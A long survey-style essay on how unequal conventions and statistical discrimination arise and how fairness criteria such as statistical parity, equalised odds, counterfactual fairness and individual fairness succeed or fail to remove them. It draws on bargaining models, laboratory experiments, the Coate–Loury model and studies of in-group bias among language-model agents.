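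Suppose a firm first offers 0.5 to a candidate whose first threshold is 0.2 and whose reference threshold is 0.6. The candidate gets 0.5, but the firm's algorithm records that 0.2 would have been enough. The firm offers 0.2 the second time, but the candidate's algorithm has raised its threshold to 0.5, so there is no deal. The candidate's threshold then falls back to 0.2, the highest at which it would have accepted every offer so far. After one more offer of 0.5, the firm offers 0.2 and neither side changes again. The candidate ends up with 0.2 because its first threshold was 0.2, even though the firm began by offering half.

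With two rounds, starting strategies can make an even greater difference. In Example 6, a firm bargains separately with two candidates who have the same merit and use the same algorithm. The firm first offers each candidate 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9. If offers are multiples of 0.05, the first candidate starts out willing to accept 0.05, would give the firm the whole surplus in round two, and ends up with 0.05. The second starts by insisting on 0.95, would give the firm only about 0.06 in round two, and ends up with 0.95.

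Kamp and Fish also simulated the two-round game, with $D=16$, $M=40$ and 300 repetitions. They fixed the reference strategies at (0.125, 0.375) for the proposer and (0.375, 0.875) for the responder, and tried every combination of the starting values 1/16, 3/16, ..., 15/16. Every run reached a Nash equilibrium, usually an unequal one. Proposers who opened with a low offer averaged less than half the surplus if their starting threshold for round two was also low, but about half or more if it was high.

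Kamp and Fish argue that designers can't rely on choosing better starting values to avoid these results, because nobody controls both sides of a real negotiation. They add that the starting values may represent people's first offers and private valuations, which depend on their information, aggressiveness and past experience. They mention a social norm that discourages women from negotiating for higher pay. If a woman's first threshold reflected this norm, Theorem 4 implies that she could still be paid less because of it after both sides had finished learning.

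The learning results are narrower than Theorem 1 because they concern Nash equilibria between two parties, without groups or other employers. Kamp and Fish motivate the algorithm by proving that it has no regret, which means that in the long run it earns, on average, at least as much as the best single strategy in hindsight. But that proof uses a different penalty and a different setting of $M$ from the convergence theorems, so Kamp and Fish haven't shown that the no-regret version also learns to split the surplus unequally.

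### Does a model with so many equilibria predict anything?

Kamp and Fish's main claim is that equal merit and equal bargaining positions don't guarantee equal pay, and one unequal equilibrium is enough to show this. An economist may object that a theory compatible with nearly any division of the surplus explains none of them, but that objection doesn't affect the main claim.

The theorem also excludes some outcomes. If each round of delay destroyed half the surplus and $\tau$ were 0.1, a firm that treated both groups alike could keep between 0.28 and 0.72 of the surplus. Very unequal deals are possible only when delay destroys little of the surplus. But the complaint is fair if someone uses the model to explain an actual pay gap, because the theorem doesn't show how likely an unequal equilibrium is or which group will lose.

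The model also contains nothing like race or sex. Kamp and Fish count two candidates as the same type if they play the same strategy, and a firm needs some way to tell the types apart. Any visible marker would work, even one unrelated to the job. Simulations and experiments are needed to test whether people base unequal conventions on such markers.

### Unequal conventions from meaningless markers

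*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) simulates a society of 100 agents, half tagged "dark" and half "light". The tags are unrelated to anything else about the agents. Agents meet in random pairs, and each demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie. If the two demands add up to more than 100 percent, both get nothing. Each agent remembers the demands and tags of its last 20 opponents. It usually makes the demand that would do best against the remembered opponents who share its current opponent's tag, but one time in five it chooses at random.

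Suppose a light agent remembers that dark opponents demanded 70 in 60% of its encounters with them. Demanding 50 would get it 20 on average, and demanding 70 at most 28, so it does better to demand 30, which it is sure to get. This gives dark agents who meet light ones a reason to keep demanding 70. In one run, after 225 periods, dark agents were getting 70 and light agents 30 whenever they met, while agents with the same tag split the pie equally. In another, dark agents dominated light ones and shared equally among themselves, but light agents could not agree even with one another.

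Axtell and colleagues also report that society will spend most of its time at or near equal sharing in the very long run if memories are long enough, the population is larger still and random choices are rare. But even without tags, a society of ten agents who remember 18 encounters needs about a million periods to get from constant conflict to equal sharing. They didn't estimate how long it takes to escape from a class system, because escapes were too rare to study even in small populations. They also illustrate each outcome with a single run, so we don't know how often classes form.

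The philosopher Cailin O'Connor develops models of this kind in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). She argues that a group can be at a disadvantage simply because it is small. Members of a minority often meet members of the majority, while most members of the majority rarely meet members of the minority, so the minority adapts faster. If it adapts by making modest demands, the majority learns to expect them. In some versions of the model, though, adapting faster is an advantage.

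People behave much like these agents. *Some Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Discrimination* (Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis, 2002) reports an experiment in which 640 people, mostly students at the University of Sydney, played the Hawk–Dove game for money. Each player chooses to be aggressive (hawk) or accommodating (dove). A hawk who meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets 0, two doves get 1 each, and two hawks lose 2 each. In 24 of the 32 sessions, players first drew a red or blue card from a pack that an instructor had shuffled in front of them, and the computer then showed them each opponent's colour.

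In 16 of these sessions, the players began with 32 rounds of Hawk–Dove. In 15 of the 16, one colour came to play hawk while the other mostly gave way, a pattern that settled by round 16 on average. After each round, the players saw the average behaviour of red and blue players, which probably helped a convention form quickly. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* reports a related result from a laboratory version with continuous play. Players in a single population stayed close to the symmetric mixture of hawks and doves, but they moved towards an unequal outcome when the experimenters divided them into two populations.

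A meaningless colour is useful because it lets players avoid fighting. Without colours, the stable outcome is for people to play hawk a third of the time, which earns everyone two-thirds of a point per meeting. Under a colour convention, the winning side gets 2 points in each meeting with the other colour and the losing side gets 0. This raises the two players' combined payoff from 1.33 to 2, but the losing side loses everything it used to earn from these meetings. A losing player who resisted alone would do even worse, getting −2.

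Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis also tried a version with a third option, which gave both players 3 if both chose it. Standard theory predicts that people will abandon this co-operative option, because playing hawk against it earns 4. Yet when the option was available from the start, a discriminatory convention formed in only one of eight sessions. When it was added after 32 rounds of ordinary Hawk–Dove, the old convention usually survived. Towards the end of those sessions, one player still played hawk and the other dove in 81% of meetings between players of different colours. Players of the disadvantaged colour co-operated in 90% of their meetings with each other, compared with 4% for players of the advantaged colour.

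This suggests that an alternative works much better before a convention forms than after, although Hargreaves-Heap and Varoufakis acknowledge that the cause could be that co-operation merely slows discrimination down. It also gives some support to Kamp and Fish's worry about late corrections, because the advantaged players didn't take the better option even though it was open to everybody.

### Populations of language models

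In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) repeated experiments of this kind with language models in place of people. Chen created about 4,400 small societies, using 15 models from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. In the main design, eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups divided points among one another for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points among itself, a member of its own group and a member of the other group.

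Without any history, the group label made agents give their own group only about two points more than the other. The history of the first ten rounds added between 3.5 and 8 points for 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the agents extended this favouritism to strangers with the same label. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points when Chen gave it an invented history in which each group had favoured itself. The same model can therefore sustain either an equal or an unequal convention, depending on the history it is given.

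Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, ran 360 simulations with six smaller models. In each, 20 agents, each given one of two invented labels, interacted for 500 turns by complimenting, criticising or co-operating. Agents trusted both groups equally when the labels were hidden. When the labels were visible, agents ended up trusting their own group more, by 0.014 to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1, though these figures partly reflect the fixed rules Lee used to convert actions into trust.

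Lee notes that an audit of the agents' actions would have missed the bias, because hostile actions were no more common overall and only the choice of recipient changed. But an auditor who compared how agents treated the two groups would have found it, so the problem lies with careless audits rather than group fairness criteria. Labels can divide agents even when they are inaccurate. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents formed factions in all 24 experiments that displayed the names of model families, whether the names were true or shuffled, and in none of the 12 that hid them.

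Language models may only be imitating experiments described in their training data. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised this objection to an earlier study in which pairs of models earned rewards for agreeing on a name. Chen's results with invented histories partly answer the objection for group favouritism. A model that was only reproducing descriptions of human group loyalty should favour its own group whatever history it was given, but favouritism almost disappeared after a history of even splits.

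In most of these experiments each group favours itself, whereas in Axtell and colleagues' class system the losing group also defers to the winning one. Chen's study comes closest to this when the invented history shows an agent's own group favouring the other group. All 15 OpenAI models then gave more to the other group, by up to nine points out of ten. They deferred because other members of their group had deferred. But Chen wrote that history, and the agents in the live societies didn't produce one like it.

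## When a fairness constraint removes a discriminatory equilibrium

In Kamp and Fish's market, one group could earn far less than another even though everyone was equally good at the job. Employers more often defend unequal hiring by citing a skill gap, which the hiring itself may have caused. Patty and Penn observe in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* that theories of statistical discrimination often allow for this, unlike most research on algorithmic fairness. These theories provide the strongest case for the fairness criteria because, in some of them, a constraint on hiring permanently closes the skill gap.

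### A reputation that proves itself right

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) provides the standard model. Workers choose whether to invest in a skill, for example by studying hard. Firms see each worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has invested, and they decide who gets the better of two jobs. "Hiring" below means giving someone the better job.

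Suppose workers' costs of investing range evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups, and the job is worth 1 to anyone who gets it. Skilled workers pass the test 30% of the time and otherwise get an unclear result. Unskilled workers get an unclear result 40% of the time and otherwise fail. A firm gains 1 by hiring a skilled worker and loses 1 by hiring an unskilled one.

Everyone who passes is skilled and everyone who fails is unskilled, so the firm only has to decide what to do about unclear results. If a share $\pi$ of a group is skilled, hiring its unclear members pays when

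$$0.7\,\pi\ \ge\ 0.4\,(1-\pi),\quad\text{that is, when } \pi\ge 4/11\approx 36.4\%$$

Firms give members of one group the benefit of the doubt. A skilled member is then certain to get the job, and an unskilled member has a 40% chance. Investing raises a worker's chances by 60 percentage points, so everyone with a cost below 0.6 invests. That is 60% of the group, well above 36.4%, so the firms' trust is justified.

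Firms distrust the other group and hire only those who pass. A skilled member has a 30% chance of getting the job and an unskilled member has none, so only 30% of the group invest. Because this is below 36.4%, the firms' distrust is also justified. They hire 76% of the trusted group and 9% of the distrusted group, although the two groups started out identical.

This equilibrium discriminates between groups of workers, and it is also bad for the firms, which earn 0.44 per member of the trusted group and only 0.09 per member of the distrusted group. No firm can fix this alone, because workers don't know which firm they will meet, so one firm's leniency hardly changes their chances. Coate and Loury add that an observer who blamed the gap on the group's inherent limitations would be wrong, even with accurate data about who is skilled.

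In this model, the trusted group gains nothing from the other group's bad reputation. As *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) points out, the two groups don't interact, so one could move to a better equilibrium without affecting the other. The survey also describes a later model in which the groups' wages depend on each other and the dominant group can profit from the discrimination. Members of that group would then have a reason to resist any remedy.

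### Statistical parity and patronising firms

Statistical parity rules out this equilibrium, but the outcome that replaces it depends on how firms comply. At first, only 30% of the distrusted group are skilled, and a firm that hired everyone in that group with a passing or unclear result would hire only 58% of the group. To equalize hiring rates, the firm must either hire some members of the distrusted group who failed or reject some members of the trusted group whose results were unclear.

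Suppose the distrusted group makes up 20% of workers. Hiring one of its failing members costs the firm 1. Turning away an unclear member of the trusted group costs only about 0.45, because 72% of them are skilled, but that group is four times as large, so the firm would have to turn away four people to narrow the gap by the same amount. It therefore hires people who failed. (If the distrusted group were more than about 31% of workers, turning people away would be cheaper.)

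Hiring people who fail makes the skill less worth having. Let $a$ be the chance that the firm hires a failing member of the distrusted group, and $\pi$ the share of that group who invest. Equal hiring rates and workers' own choices require

$$1-0.6\,(1-a)(1-\pi)=0.76\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi=0.6\,(1-a)$$

Together these give $\pi(1-\pi)=0.24$, which has two solutions. In one, 60% of the distrusted group invest and the groups are equal. In the other, 40% invest and the firm hires a third of those who fail, which is the kind of outcome Coate and Loury call patronising.

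| | Trusted group | Distrusted group, no constraint | Distrusted group, statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who invest | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Skilled worker's chance of the job | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Unskilled worker's chance of the job | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Share of the group that firms hire | 76% | 9% | 76% |
| Share of those hired who are skilled | 79% | 100% | 53% |

The market also moves toward the patronising outcome. If firms expect each new generation of workers to resemble the last, the share of the distrusted group who invest rises from 30% to 34%, then 37%, and settles at 40%. The equal outcome is unstable, because if slightly less than 60% of the group invests, firms start hiring people who failed and the share drops further.

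The constraint leaves members of the distrusted group much better off materially. Their average payoff, the value of the job minus the cost of investing, is 0.68, compared with 0.045 before the constraint and 0.58 in the trusted group. But they don't gain an equal reputation, because firms still believe, correctly, that they are less skilled. A relational egalitarian could reasonably say that parity has replaced a hierarchy in jobs with a hierarchy in esteem.

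The parity constraint could be temporary in this example. Once 40% of the distrusted group invest, the group is above the 36.4% at which firms are willing to hire people with unclear results. If the government then lifted the constraint, firms would stop hiring people who failed but keep hiring those with unclear results, and investment would rise to 60%.

With other numbers, the same formulas give a much worse result. Suppose that only 20% of unskilled workers and 30% of skilled workers get unclear results, the job is worth 0.9, and a wrong hire costs three times what a right one earns. Then 72% of the trusted group invests, but only 63% of the distrusted group does, just below the 66.7% that firms require. If the distrusted group is 5% of workers, the parity constraint lowers its investment rate to 28%. Lifting the constraint would only return the rate to 63%, so the group would keep its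 equal share of jobs only while the constraint stayed in force.

Coate and Loury also give a condition under which statistical parity leaves no discriminatory equilibrium. When firms raise the hiring standard for a group, they exclude more of its members, but they may also lead more of them to invest. If the first effect is always larger, a higher standard always lowers the share hired. Each hiring rate then corresponds to only one standard, so firms that hire both groups at the same rate must hold them to the same standard. As a rough guide, this happens when the test reveals little, or when the skill is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives. If the job in the first example were worth 0.8, 48% of the trusted group and 24% of the distrusted group would invest. Imposing statistical parity would leave only equilibria in which both groups invest at the same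 rate.

### Equalised odds and the incentive to invest

Parity can fail because firms may satisfy it by hiring unskilled people, which weakens the incentive to become skilled. Equalised odds closes this route. A worker with cost $c$ invests when

$$w\,(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})>c$$

where $w$ is the value of the job, and TPR and FPR, the true and false positive rates, are a skilled and an unskilled worker's chances of getting it. Under equalised odds, groups with the same costs and rewards must therefore invest equally. The patronising outcome fails the test because firms hire 60% of the unskilled in one group and 40% in the other. An auditor who checked only equal opportunity, the weaker version that looks at skilled workers alone, would have passed it.

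The constraint requires the firm, starting from the original equilibrium, to treat unclear results the same way for both groups. When the distrusted group is 20% of workers, 54% of all workers are skilled, so the firm gives everyone with an unclear result the benefit of the doubt. In both groups, 60% of workers then invest in skills, and they would continue to do so if the constraint were removed. The fairness criterion has removed the discriminatory equilibrium, made the firm better off and harmed nobody in the trusted group.

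But if the trusted group were less than about 21% of workers, too few people overall would be skilled at the start. The firm would comply by hiring only those who pass, and the trusted group would fall to 30% as well. This outcome is an equilibrium whatever the groups' sizes, and it satisfies statistical parity, equalised odds and sufficiency because the groups are identical. Everyone, including the firm, would prefer the equilibrium at 60%, but both equilibria satisfy the criteria, just as offering every applicant the same low wage would.

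Equalised odds is also harder to enforce than parity. To measure the true positive rate, a regulator must find out how many of the people the firm turned away were skilled, and nobody observes them in the job. Coate and Loury studied parity because they assumed that an outsider sees whom a firm promotes but not the evidence it relied on. For the same reason, they set aside the option of directly ordering firms to ignore group membership. They give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions.

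### The same logic in criminal justice

A government might want equalised odds even if it cared nothing for fairness. In the model of Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, people decide whether to commit a crime, and a court that sees only a noisy signal of guilt decides whom to punish. A person commits the crime if its gain over a lawful alternative, divided by the penalty, is at least

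$$\Delta=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

where a "positive" is now a guilty verdict. $\Delta$ is how much more likely someone is to face punishment if guilty than if innocent.

The groups differ in their lawful opportunities, and therefore in their crime rates. To minimize crime, a court should maximize $\Delta$ in each group. If signals depend on guilt or innocence in the same way in both groups, the same rule does this for both, and the error rates are equal. Sufficiency generally fails because the crime rates differ.

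The court could predict guilt more accurately by taking each group's crime rate into account. But Jung and colleagues argue that individuals have no control over their group's crime rate, so a court that punishes on that basis weakens their reason to obey the law. This result depends on the court committing to its rule in advance. A firm that cares about profit has no such reason to ignore a group's record, which is why the constraint matters in hiring.

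This seems to favour ProPublica over Northpointe in the dispute about COMPAS. The application is loose, though, because the court in Jung and colleagues' model judges past crimes, while COMPAS predicts future ones. Their result still holds if, more realistically, the police choose whom to search and aim for successful searches rather than less crime. The court should then equalise error rates among the people searched.

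### When groups differ in costs, rewards or tests

The good result for equalised odds assumes that both groups face the same costs and rewards. Suppose the distrusted group went to worse schools, so its costs of investing range from 0 to 1.5. Even if firms give everyone the benefit of the doubt, only 40% of this group will invest, compared with 60% of the other. Equalised odds holds, but the skill gap remains. A gap also remains if the job is worth less to one group, perhaps because it pays them less. Coate and Loury rule out unequal pay by assuming equal-pay laws already work.

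When investing in skills is harder for one group, statistical parity can widen the skill gap. To raise the hiring rate of the group with worse schools from 64% to 76%, firms would hire half of its failing members, and the share who invest would fall from 40% to 20%. Coate and Loury show that even a modest preference, well short of parity, can widen a skill gap this way when firms already set a low standard for both groups.

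The good result also assumes that the test works equally well for both groups. Suppose that unskilled members of the distrusted group get unclear results 60% of the time, because firms find their qualifications harder to read. Firms would now give the group the benefit of the doubt only if 46% of its members invested, but only 40% would invest even if they received it. The group's investment rate therefore stays at 30%, while the trusted group's can still reach 60%.

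Equalised odds makes this worse. A firm that hired every applicant with an unclear result would hire 60% of the unskilled in the distrusted group, so it would have to hire 60% in the trusted group too. Then 40% of each group would invest, and the firm would earn more by hiring only those who pass. In the only equilibrium left, 30% of each group invests, so the constraint closes the gap only by lowering the trusted group's rate.

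In Jung and colleagues' model, the rule that minimises crime may equalise neither error rate when the signals differ between groups, and requiring equal error rates can then increase crime. This can happen even if the best available rule deters both groups equally.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, study another difference, in which firms could identify every skilled worker but the signs of skill vary by group. Letters of recommendation, for example, tend to praise different qualities in men and women. In a simple case, skilled members of group 1 score above 50 on a test and skilled members of group 2 score above 70, and the firm must use one cut-off for everybody. If the groups are equally large, costs range evenly from 0 to 1, the job is worth 0.5, and right and wrong hires matter equally,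 their formulas give three equilibria:

| Cut-off | Group 1 invests | Group 2 invests | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 36% | Yes |
| 58 | 42% | 42% | No |
| 70 | 30% | 50% | Yes |

At a cut-off of 70, the firm rejects many skilled members of group 1, so fewer of them invest. At 50, it hires many unskilled members of group 2, so that group invests less instead. The balanced equilibrium at 58 is unstable, since any small disturbance moves the firm towards one of the others.

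If the firm gives each group its own cut-off, it makes no mistakes, equalised odds holds, and half of each group invests. Using group membership here removes an inequality that ignoring it would sustain. But Liu and colleagues warn that separate rules can harm a group when no test identifies its skilled members perfectly. In Coate and Loury's market, for example, separate rules let firms demand a clear pass from one group and not from the other. Whether a regulator should allow separate rules therefore depends on how good the tests are, which none of the fairness criteria measures directly.

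### Temporary constraints and lasting effects

A constraint with side effects may still be worth having if it can end once it has achieved its purpose. In *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) prove that a constraint can do this in a two-stage model. Firms must satisfy statistical parity when they hire for entry-level jobs, but later they hire freely, based on each worker's record. Both groups have the same distribution of ability, but members of the group with the worse reputation pay more for their education because they have fewer resources and connections.

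Parity at the entry stage lets equally able people from both groups start a career. As members of the disadvantaged group build up good records, their group's reputation improves, which makes education easier for the next generation to get. Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge on the same reputation and that this state is stable. Firms then choose equal shares of both groups without being required to. Hu and Chen also show that, if demand for skilled workers is high enough to keep their wage at its maximum, the disadvantaged group ends up better off than under hiring without the constraint, and the other group ends up no worse off.

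Patronising doesn't arise in Hu and Chen's model because firms can see how much each worker has invested. They may set a lower requirement for one group, but nobody gets in without meeting it. In Coate and Loury's model, firms can't see investment, and a lower standard lets in people who haven't invested. Hu and Chen also tie the difference in costs to reputation, so the difference disappears when reputations become equal. If it came from family wealth or the quality of local schools, equal reputations alone wouldn't remove it.

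Two other models support interventions for different reasons. In *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020), firms hire few minority candidates, so they have too little data to judge them accurately and continue to underestimate them. The remedies are a hiring subsidy or the Rooney Rule, which requires firms to interview at least one minority candidate. Either should end once firms have learned enough. In Gu and Norman's *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020), firms treat identical groups unequally because the groups have chosen different occupations. Affirmative action in this model eliminates the unequal equilibria without distorting anyone's incentives.

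These results suggest that a temporary constraint's long-term effect depends on whether it changes something that persists after it ends, such as data on minority workers or a group's reputation. A quota that firms fill with people who failed the test may have no lasting effect.

A fairness constraint can also harm a disadvantaged group when decisions change the people they are about. In an invented example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. If statistical parity leads a bank to lend to more members of a poor group, and the new borrowers have a 50% chance of repaying, their scores fall by 25 points on average. If defaulting lowered scores by only 25 points, the same loans would raise them by 12.5 on average. Jung and colleagues describe two studies of such effects, by Liu and others on delayed impact (2018) and by Mouzannar and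 others (2019), in which people don't act strategically but earlier decisions alter their later characteristics. Many common fairness constraints could help or harm in the long run, depending on how decisions changed people.

Recent work on long-term fairness reaches a similar conclusion. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) finds that no fairness intervention helps in every setting, since some constraints weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve its qualifications while others raise long-run welfare. *FairSense* (2025) presents a method for simulating a system many times to measure how much its unfairness grows on average. In one simulated lending system, feedback widened the gap between two groups until the lender violated statistical parity.

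A policy without a fairness constraint may even do better than one with it. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) compares four ways of selecting people repeatedly when selection affects their future scores. One picks whoever is most useful now, one picks whoever is expected to improve most, and two limit the gap between groups. Selecting for improvement reduced the gap and produced more total utility than the other three policies. The result comes from five simulated runs and presumably depends on who has the most room to improve. If advantaged people gained more from each opportunity, selecting for improvement could widen the gap.

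### Regulating what a firm's model predicts

Coate and Loury's regulator couldn't order firms to apply one standard because it couldn't see how they judged people. But when firms use hiring software, an auditor can inspect the trained model's predictions. Zhu (2025), in *Interventions Against Machine-Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, uses this to design a rule called common identity.

For each applicant, the model predicts the chance that someone with those features is skilled, once as if the applicant belonged to the trusted group and once as if the applicant belonged to the distrusted group. The firm must average the two predictions, using the same weights for everybody, and hire everyone whose average exceeds a single cut-off:

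$$\text{score}(x)=\alpha_1 f(1,x)+\alpha_2 f(2,x),\qquad \alpha_1+\alpha_2=1$$

In the first example, an applicant with an unclear result has a 72% chance of being skilled in the trusted group and a 43% chance in the distrusted group. With equal weights, every unclear applicant scores about 58%, every passing applicant 100% and every failing applicant 0. The firm can no longer hire unclear or failing applicants from one group without hiring those with the same result from the other. This removes both the original discriminatory equilibrium and the patronising one. Zhu proves that only equilibria with equal standards remain in Coate and Loury's model.

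Deleting the protected attribute from the training data wouldn't achieve this. The model would still average the two groups' predictions, but with weights that depend on how common each group is among people with the same features. If an applicant's postcode shows that they almost certainly belong to the distrusted group, the average will be almost identical to that group's prediction. Fixed weights prevent the postcode from having this effect.

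Zhu asks for equal standards instead of equal incentives because a firm could equalise incentives by accepting everyone in one group and no one in the other, which would leave neither group with any incentive. When the test works the same way in both groups, equal standards also produce equalised odds, and the regulator doesn't have to find out how many rejected applicants were skilled. Zhu assumes for most of the analysis that the model's predictions are accurate, but argues that the rule is fairly robust to mislabelled data, unrepresentative samples and features that look worse for one group.

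Common identity is probably the best answer to the patronising equilibrium, provided that firms use a model to decide and regulators can access it. In the example, it has the same limit as equalised odds, because both groups can remain at 30% even if a firm applies one standard to everyone by hiring only those who pass.

### Paying workers or firms, and a laboratory test

Coate and Loury favoured paying members of the distrusted group a bonus for getting the good job. In the first example, a bonus of 0.25 would raise the share who invest from 30% to 37.5%, just enough for firms to give them the benefit of the doubt. Investment would then jump to 75% and fall to 60% as the government phased out the bonus. A bonus below about 0.21 would have no lasting effect, because firms would never change their standard.

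Paying firms to hire from the group is riskier, because a large enough subsidy leads them to hire people who failed, which has the same drawback as parity. Coate and Loury think affirmative action may be the only remedy when firms hire nobody from a group. No bonus will then persuade its members to invest, because they don't expect to receive it.

In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) produced statistical discrimination in an experimental labour market, then paid firms to hire from the disadvantaged group. They varied the size and duration of the subsidy. Every version practically eliminated discriminatory hiring while it lasted, but few of the benefits survived after it ended.

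This is evidence against the idea that a short intervention will move a market permanently to a better equilibrium. But the experiment didn't directly test statistical parity or equalised odds, because firms could refuse the subsidy and keep discriminating. A laboratory session also couldn't reproduce the slow process in Hu and Chen's model, where one generation's record lowers the cost of education for the next.

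## Whether individual and causal criteria detect more than group criteria

Statistical parity, equalised odds and sufficiency compare whole groups, so a firm can satisfy them when differences between individuals cancel out. Suppose a firm pays any woman 0.4 less than a man with the same experience. By chance, every woman who applies has ten years' experience and every man has five, and the extra five years raise a wage by 0.4. Everyone then earns 1.5, so statistical parity holds. But each woman would have earned 1.9 as a man, so the firm violates counterfactual fairness.

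Individual fairness wouldn't help these women, because it limits how differently a firm may treat similar people but never requires a firm to treat different people differently. It does help if a firm underpays shy applicants, and shyness is irrelevant to the work and equally common in both sexes. Comparing two equally able applicants, only one of whom is shy, will then reveal underpayment that a comparison of men with women would not show.

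Individual and causal criteria can detect more than group criteria. But individual criteria need a similarity measure and causal criteria need a causal model, and whoever supplies the measure or model can change whether an algorithm counts as fair.

### A firm that pays what people ask

Suppose men and women are equally productive, and the payoffs are those of the hiring game, in which the firm and the worker divide a surplus of 1. Men ask for a wage of 1.5, but women ask for 1.1 because of the social norm against women negotiating that Kamp and Fish mention. The firm's software ignores sex and pays everyone what they ask, so a man gets half the surplus and a woman gets a tenth.

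| Criterion | Does the firm satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Statistical parity | No, because all the men and none of the women get at least 1.5 |
| Equalised odds | No, because the men and women have the same true label |
| Sufficiency | Yes, because everyone has the same true label |
| Counterfactual fairness | No, because changing a woman's sex would change what she asks for |
| Path-specific fairness, if sex may affect pay through the ask | Yes |
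| Path-specific fairness, if it may not | No |
| Individual fairness, if similarity means equal productivity | No |
| Individual fairness, if similarity also depends on the ask | Yes |

For individual fairness, the table measures the gap between two wages as a fraction of 3, the highest wage in the game, so wages of 1.5 and 1.1 are about 0.13 apart. If only productivity counts, the distance between a man and a woman is 0, and they must earn the same. If asks also count, on the same scale, the man and the woman are about 0.13 apart too, and the firm just meets the criterion.

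Statistical parity, the crudest of these criteria, detects the gap without anyone having to decide whether the request matters. Unlike a causal model, it doesn't show where the gap comes from.

### Which causal paths count

Path-specific fairness is a more flexible version of counterfactual fairness, which lets a protected attribute affect decisions along some causal paths but not others. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, define it as follows. Let $D$ be the decision, $\Pi$ the set of forbidden paths from the protected attribute $A$ to $D$, and $W$ some or all of a person's recorded features. The condition is

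$$\mathbb{E}[D_{\Pi,A,a'}\mid W]=\mathbb{E}[D\mid W]$$

for every value $a'$. On the left is the decision that a person would get if their attribute changed to $a'$ along the forbidden paths and kept its actual value along all the others.

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate this with college admissions. Race affects an applicant's educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation and their score on a standardised test. A college might accept that race affects admission through preparation, but object if it affects scores through access to test coaching. To check the second path, an auditor changes an applicant's race in the model and works out their new opportunities. The auditor then recalculates the test score from the new opportunities and the original preparation. If the chance of admission changes, the college has violated the criterion.

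For the firm that pays what people ask, the only causal path to check runs from sex to the amount people ask for, and from that amount to the wage. An employer could say that adults are responsible for their own demands, and that a man who asked for 1.1 would get 1.1 too. A critic could say that the firm profits from a norm that women didn't choose. The model lets them state precisely what they disagree about, which is whether to forbid this path, but they might agree about every arrow in the model and still not settle that question.

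Suppose the firm would also turn away a woman who asked for 1.5, although it hires men who ask for that much. Sex then affects the decision directly. An auditor who took a woman's record and changed only her sex would miss this, because a man who asks for 1.1 also gets 1.1. The auditor would have to take the record of a man who asked for 1.5 and change only his sex. No real woman has asked for 1.5, so past hiring records can't show how the firm would treat one who did. With hiring software, the auditor can enter an invented applicant. This is an advantage of the causal approach, because it can show how a firm would respond to something nobody has tried.

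The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) notes that path-specific methods, like counterfactual fairness, take the causal graph as given. To forbid only part of the effect of women's requests, such as the part due to fear of seeming pushy, one would first have to separate that part from the effects of every other reason for asking for less.

### Who decides which people are similar

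Individual fairness requires no causal model, but someone has to decide how similar two people are. In *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, Ilvento (2019) considers the lack of a similarity measure the biggest obstacle to using the criterion, and proposes to learn one from the judgments of a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers easy questions about whether one applicant is more like a second or a third, and harder ones about exactly how far apart two applicants are on a scale from 0 to 1.

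Ilvento's method keeps the hard questions to a minimum. It picks a reference applicant $r$ and uses the easy questions to sort everyone else by their distance from $r$. The arbiter then gives exact distances for a few people on the sorted list, which is enough to estimate the rest. For any two applicants $x$ and $y$,

$$|d(r,x)-d(r,y)|\ \le\ d(x,y)$$

If $x$ is 0.3 from the reference applicant and $y$ is 0.5 from it, $x$ and $y$ must be at least 0.2 apart. The firm can safely treat them as exactly 0.2 apart, because a decision rule that treats them similarly enough for that distance also does so for any larger one. But the true distance could be as high as 0.8, so the firm might have to treat very different people almost alike. The firm can reduce this problem by using several reference applicants and taking the largest estimate for each pair.

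Other proposals need less information from people. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) only needs them to judge who is equally deserving, and concedes that their answers will be subjective, noisy and often incomplete. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) also allows one-sided judgments, such as that one person should do at least as well as another. This could help the women with ten years' experience, if someone judged that they should earn more than men with five.

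*An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) tries to recover a similarity measure from people's judgments about defendants' risk of reoffending. These judgments may be easier to collect than direct comparisons between defendants, but people who overestimate the risk posed by black defendants would build that error into the measure.

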